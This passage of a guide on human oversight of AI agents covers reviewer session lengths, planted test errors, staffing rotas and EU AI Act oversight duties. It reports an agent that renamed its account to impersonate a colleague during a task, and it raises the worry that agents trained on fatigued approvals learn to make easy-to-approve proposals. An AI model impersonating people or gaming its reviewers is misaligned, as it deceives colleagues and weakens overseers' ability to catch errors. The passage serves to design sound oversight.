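| Shuffle | Put proposals of equal urgency in random order | Judgement |
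| Read twice | Give the highest-stakes proposals to a second, blind reader | Judgement, with breast screening as a precedent |
| Relieve | Offer a break after a missed planted error | Judgement |

Removing proposals from human review comes first because it reduces the work in every later step. The reduction can be large. In OpenAI's figures, only three of 10,000 agent actions ended with a question to the user. But the removed proposals still need checks, because no reviewer sees the errors among them. Part of the random sample for second reading should therefore come from actions that the classifier approved by itself. This first step is also the time to ask whether the system is ready for use. According to the EDPS, a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production until it is fixed.

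Grouping related steps gives the reviewer fewer decisions and more context for each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A reviewer approving each step separately would have seen one odd change followed by a long series of harmless messages. Showing the name change beside the original request would have given the reviewer a better chance of noticing that it didn't belong in the task.

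The same study covers 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. This favours reviewing an agent's plan early over checking only the finished work. But a plan reveals only some errors. In 37 runs the error arose in setting the task's scope or choosing what to do, and in 34 it arose in carrying out a step. A team would therefore need another review partway through. Wang and colleagues found that the record often contained what a reviewer would need, since in 72% of the runs something in it contradicted the error before the failure. An AI model did the classifying, and the study includes no successful runs, so it cannot show how often reviewers would raise false alarms.

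Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This suits edits that a reviewer can undo. But an agent must get approval before it deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment, and it should never include such an action in a large batch of harmless edits, where the reviewer could miss it.

The 45-minute limit is a compromise. Airport screeners did about as well in sessions averaging 35 minutes as in sessions of 21, and breast screening experts read for over two hours without reliably finding fewer cancers. Both groups were trained specialists who could stop early. Forty-five minutes seems cautious for someone who spends several minutes on each proposal and probably too long for someone who answers a prompt every few seconds. For rapid work, a limit on the number of items makes more sense. A limit of 25 prompts would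 end the session well before the fiftieth, after which Anthropic's testers refused few dangerous commands, but no experiment has tested that number. After a month or so of planted errors, the team should adjust the session length according to its own results.

Work between review sessions should differ from reviewing. Writing test cases or investigating past errors would qualify, but moving to another approval queue probably would not. The EDPS recommends rotation to prevent habituation, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between doing a task with AI and without it. Alternating also maintains the skills reviewers need to recognise a bad proposal.

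Shuffling the queue helps separate the effect of time on task from the difficulty of the proposals. Reviewers who choose their own order may take the easy proposals first, so a late fall in the catch rate could come from harder material. Shuffling probably won't help reviewers catch more errors, since reversing the reading order in breast screening found no more cancers. Urgent and high-risk proposals should still come first, with the order randomized only among proposals of similar urgency.

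Adding a second reviewer increases false rejections if either reviewer can block a proposal. Two reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of good proposals would together block nearly 10% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. A third person or a rule is therefore needed to settle disagreements, and the EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker.

One missed planted error is weak evidence that a reviewer is having a bad session. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of planted errors but catches only 60% in one session out of ten. After one miss, the chance that this is a bad session is 18%, and after two in a row it is 31%. That is enough to justify a ten-minute break, but not retraining, which Mitchell and colleagues list as another possible response to a miss. With 12 planted errors a day and an 80% catch rate, the whole team would take only two or three such breaks a day. A team should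 reserve retraining for reviewers who repeatedly miss the same kind of error, and should first check whether colleagues miss it too, since the screen may be the cause.

### A rota for 600 proposals a day

Suppose the team receives 600 proposals a day after removal and grouping, and each takes three minutes to review. That is 30 hours of reviewing. If each person reviews for 4.5 hours a day, in six sessions of 45 minutes, the team needs 30 ÷ 4.5 = 6.7 people, so seven. Reviewing 20% of the proposals a second time adds 120 reviews, or six hours. The total is then 36 hours, which takes exactly eight people.

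All of these inputs are illustrative, and no study shows that 4.5 hours is the right amount of reviewing for a day. That amount leaves 3.5 hours of an eight-hour day for breaks, meetings and other work. The next table shows how the answer changes with the inputs, keeping the second reading at 20%.

| Situation | Review hours a day | People |
|---|---|---|
| 600 proposals at 3 minutes | 36 | 8 |
| 600 proposals at 2 minutes | 24 | 6 |
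| 600 proposals at 5 minutes | 60 | 14 |
| 1,200 proposals at 3 minutes | 72 | 16 |
| 300 proposals at 3 minutes | 18 | 4 |
| 300 harder proposals at 5 minutes | 30 | 7 |

Review time matters as much as volume, and managers can easily underestimate it. In the EDPS's example of an image of a driver, a reviewer can confirm in a moment that the picture shows someone driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver has committed an offence. A team should time careful reviews of its own material before it sets the number of staff. The last row shows why a filter may reduce staffing less than expected. If it removes the easier half of the proposals, the team shrinks from eight people to seven rather than to four.

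A team of eight also has no spare time. The 12 planted errors add 36 minutes a day, or about four and a half minutes per person. If one person is ill, the other seven have 31.5 hours, enough for all the first readings but only 30 of the 120 second ones. The team then has to skip second readings, let proposals wait or work faster. It should decide which in advance, because working faster is the easiest choice on a busy afternoon, and neither the backlog nor the approval rate will show the loss of quality. A ninth person would give the team time for the planted errors on a normal day. If one of the nine were ill, the other eight could still do every first and second reading, but would be 36 minutes short for the planted errors.

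A rota also cannot keep up if the number of proposals grows without limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), says that such systems can fail when oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. If the number of proposals doubled every six months, a team of eight would have to grow to 32 within a year. The alternative is to reduce the number of proposals by restricting what the agent can do or how many copies of it run at once.

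### The user who approves their own agent's actions

Most of this protocol assumes a team of reviewers. A developer who approves commands while an agent works on their code cannot hand over to a colleague after 45 minutes, and if they take a break, the agent either stops or continues without review.

| | User approving live | Staffed team |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the request | Knows what they meant | Depends on what the screen shows |
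| Competing goal | Wants to finish the task | Reviewing is the job |
| Relief | None | A colleague takes over |
| Second reader | Rarely available | Part of the rota |
| Usual delay | Seconds, if the user is there | Minutes or hours |
| Planted errors | Interrupt the user's own work | Routine |

The EDPS recommends that people who oversee a system do no other tasks at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit if the proposal is approved. A user who supervises their own agent meets neither condition, however careful they are. But only the user knows what they meant by an instruction, such as whether "clean up old branches" included those on the remote server.

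It therefore makes sense to divide the questions between the user and the team. The agent can ask the user about intent, preferably in one conversation about the plan before work starts, and send irreversible changes to a colleague who has no stake in the task. The team cannot answer every prompt, because an agent that asked for permission 20 times during a task would wait more than three hours if each answer took ten minutes.

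For users who work alone, the remaining options are to reduce the number of prompts, limit what the agent can damage, and show the original request beside any action that cannot be undone. An employer could also plant harmless test prompts in its own developers' sessions, with their agreement. This would produce the data that Anthropic's study lacks, including how the same person performs at the fifth prompt and the fiftieth. Each test interrupts work, so one a week per developer might be a reasonable start.

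### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as decisions about public benefits, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general coding agent would not normally count as high-risk, though a tool that assessed benefit claims in the EU probably would.

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely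 too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewers can lack authority even when they may formally overrule the system. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the result, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes, so shorter sessions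 would not have helped them much.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

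Article 14 sets no maximum session length or number of decisions, and no official EU guidance on the Act appears to have set either by early December 2026. In May, the European Commission promised in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) to issue further guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, but it does not seem to have published them. Such guidelines would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

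The EDPS checklist comes closest to setting an official limit. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift and compulsory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions, but gives no figures for either. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Employers therefore have to choose their own limits, and records of how reviewers handled planted errors would justify those limits much better than a number borrowed from another industry.

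### Should the schedule follow the reviewer or the agent?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation, and shifts that divide long-running or high-stakes work among several people. They also want reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. They argue for scheduled measures because tired people have trouble noticing that they are tired, whereas a fixed break or a planted error works whether or not they notice. Their position paper draws on earlier research. It does not test the measures on people who supervise agents or suggest how long a session should be.

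Other guidance from 2026 bases the timing of review on what the agent does. Under Singapore's official framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints where a person must give approval, especially before sensitive actions. The triggers are high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. Under a related approach, graduated autonomy, organisations relax these requirements as an agent builds a record of reliable work. They combine advance approval with monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems.

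Both approaches hold that people should not be asked to approve every action and that consequential actions deserve more attention. Graduated autonomy reduces review after a long clean record, but Mitchell and colleagues think such a record may be a warning sign, because tired reviewers also produce clean records. They worry that developers will then train agents on those approvals, which would reward agents for proposals that are easy to approve without careful review.

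An organisation needs to know what share of bad proposals its reviewers catch before it gives an agent more freedom. If an agent makes 3,000 proposals without an error, its true error rate is very likely below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper limit when no errors have occurred.) But the organisation knows only that its reviewers found no errors. If they catch 20% of bad proposals, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (3,000 × 20%), or 0.5%. At 600 proposals a day, that raises the limit from 0.6 bad proposals a day to 3. The organisation should treat its reviewers' catch rate on planted errors as an optimistic estimate.
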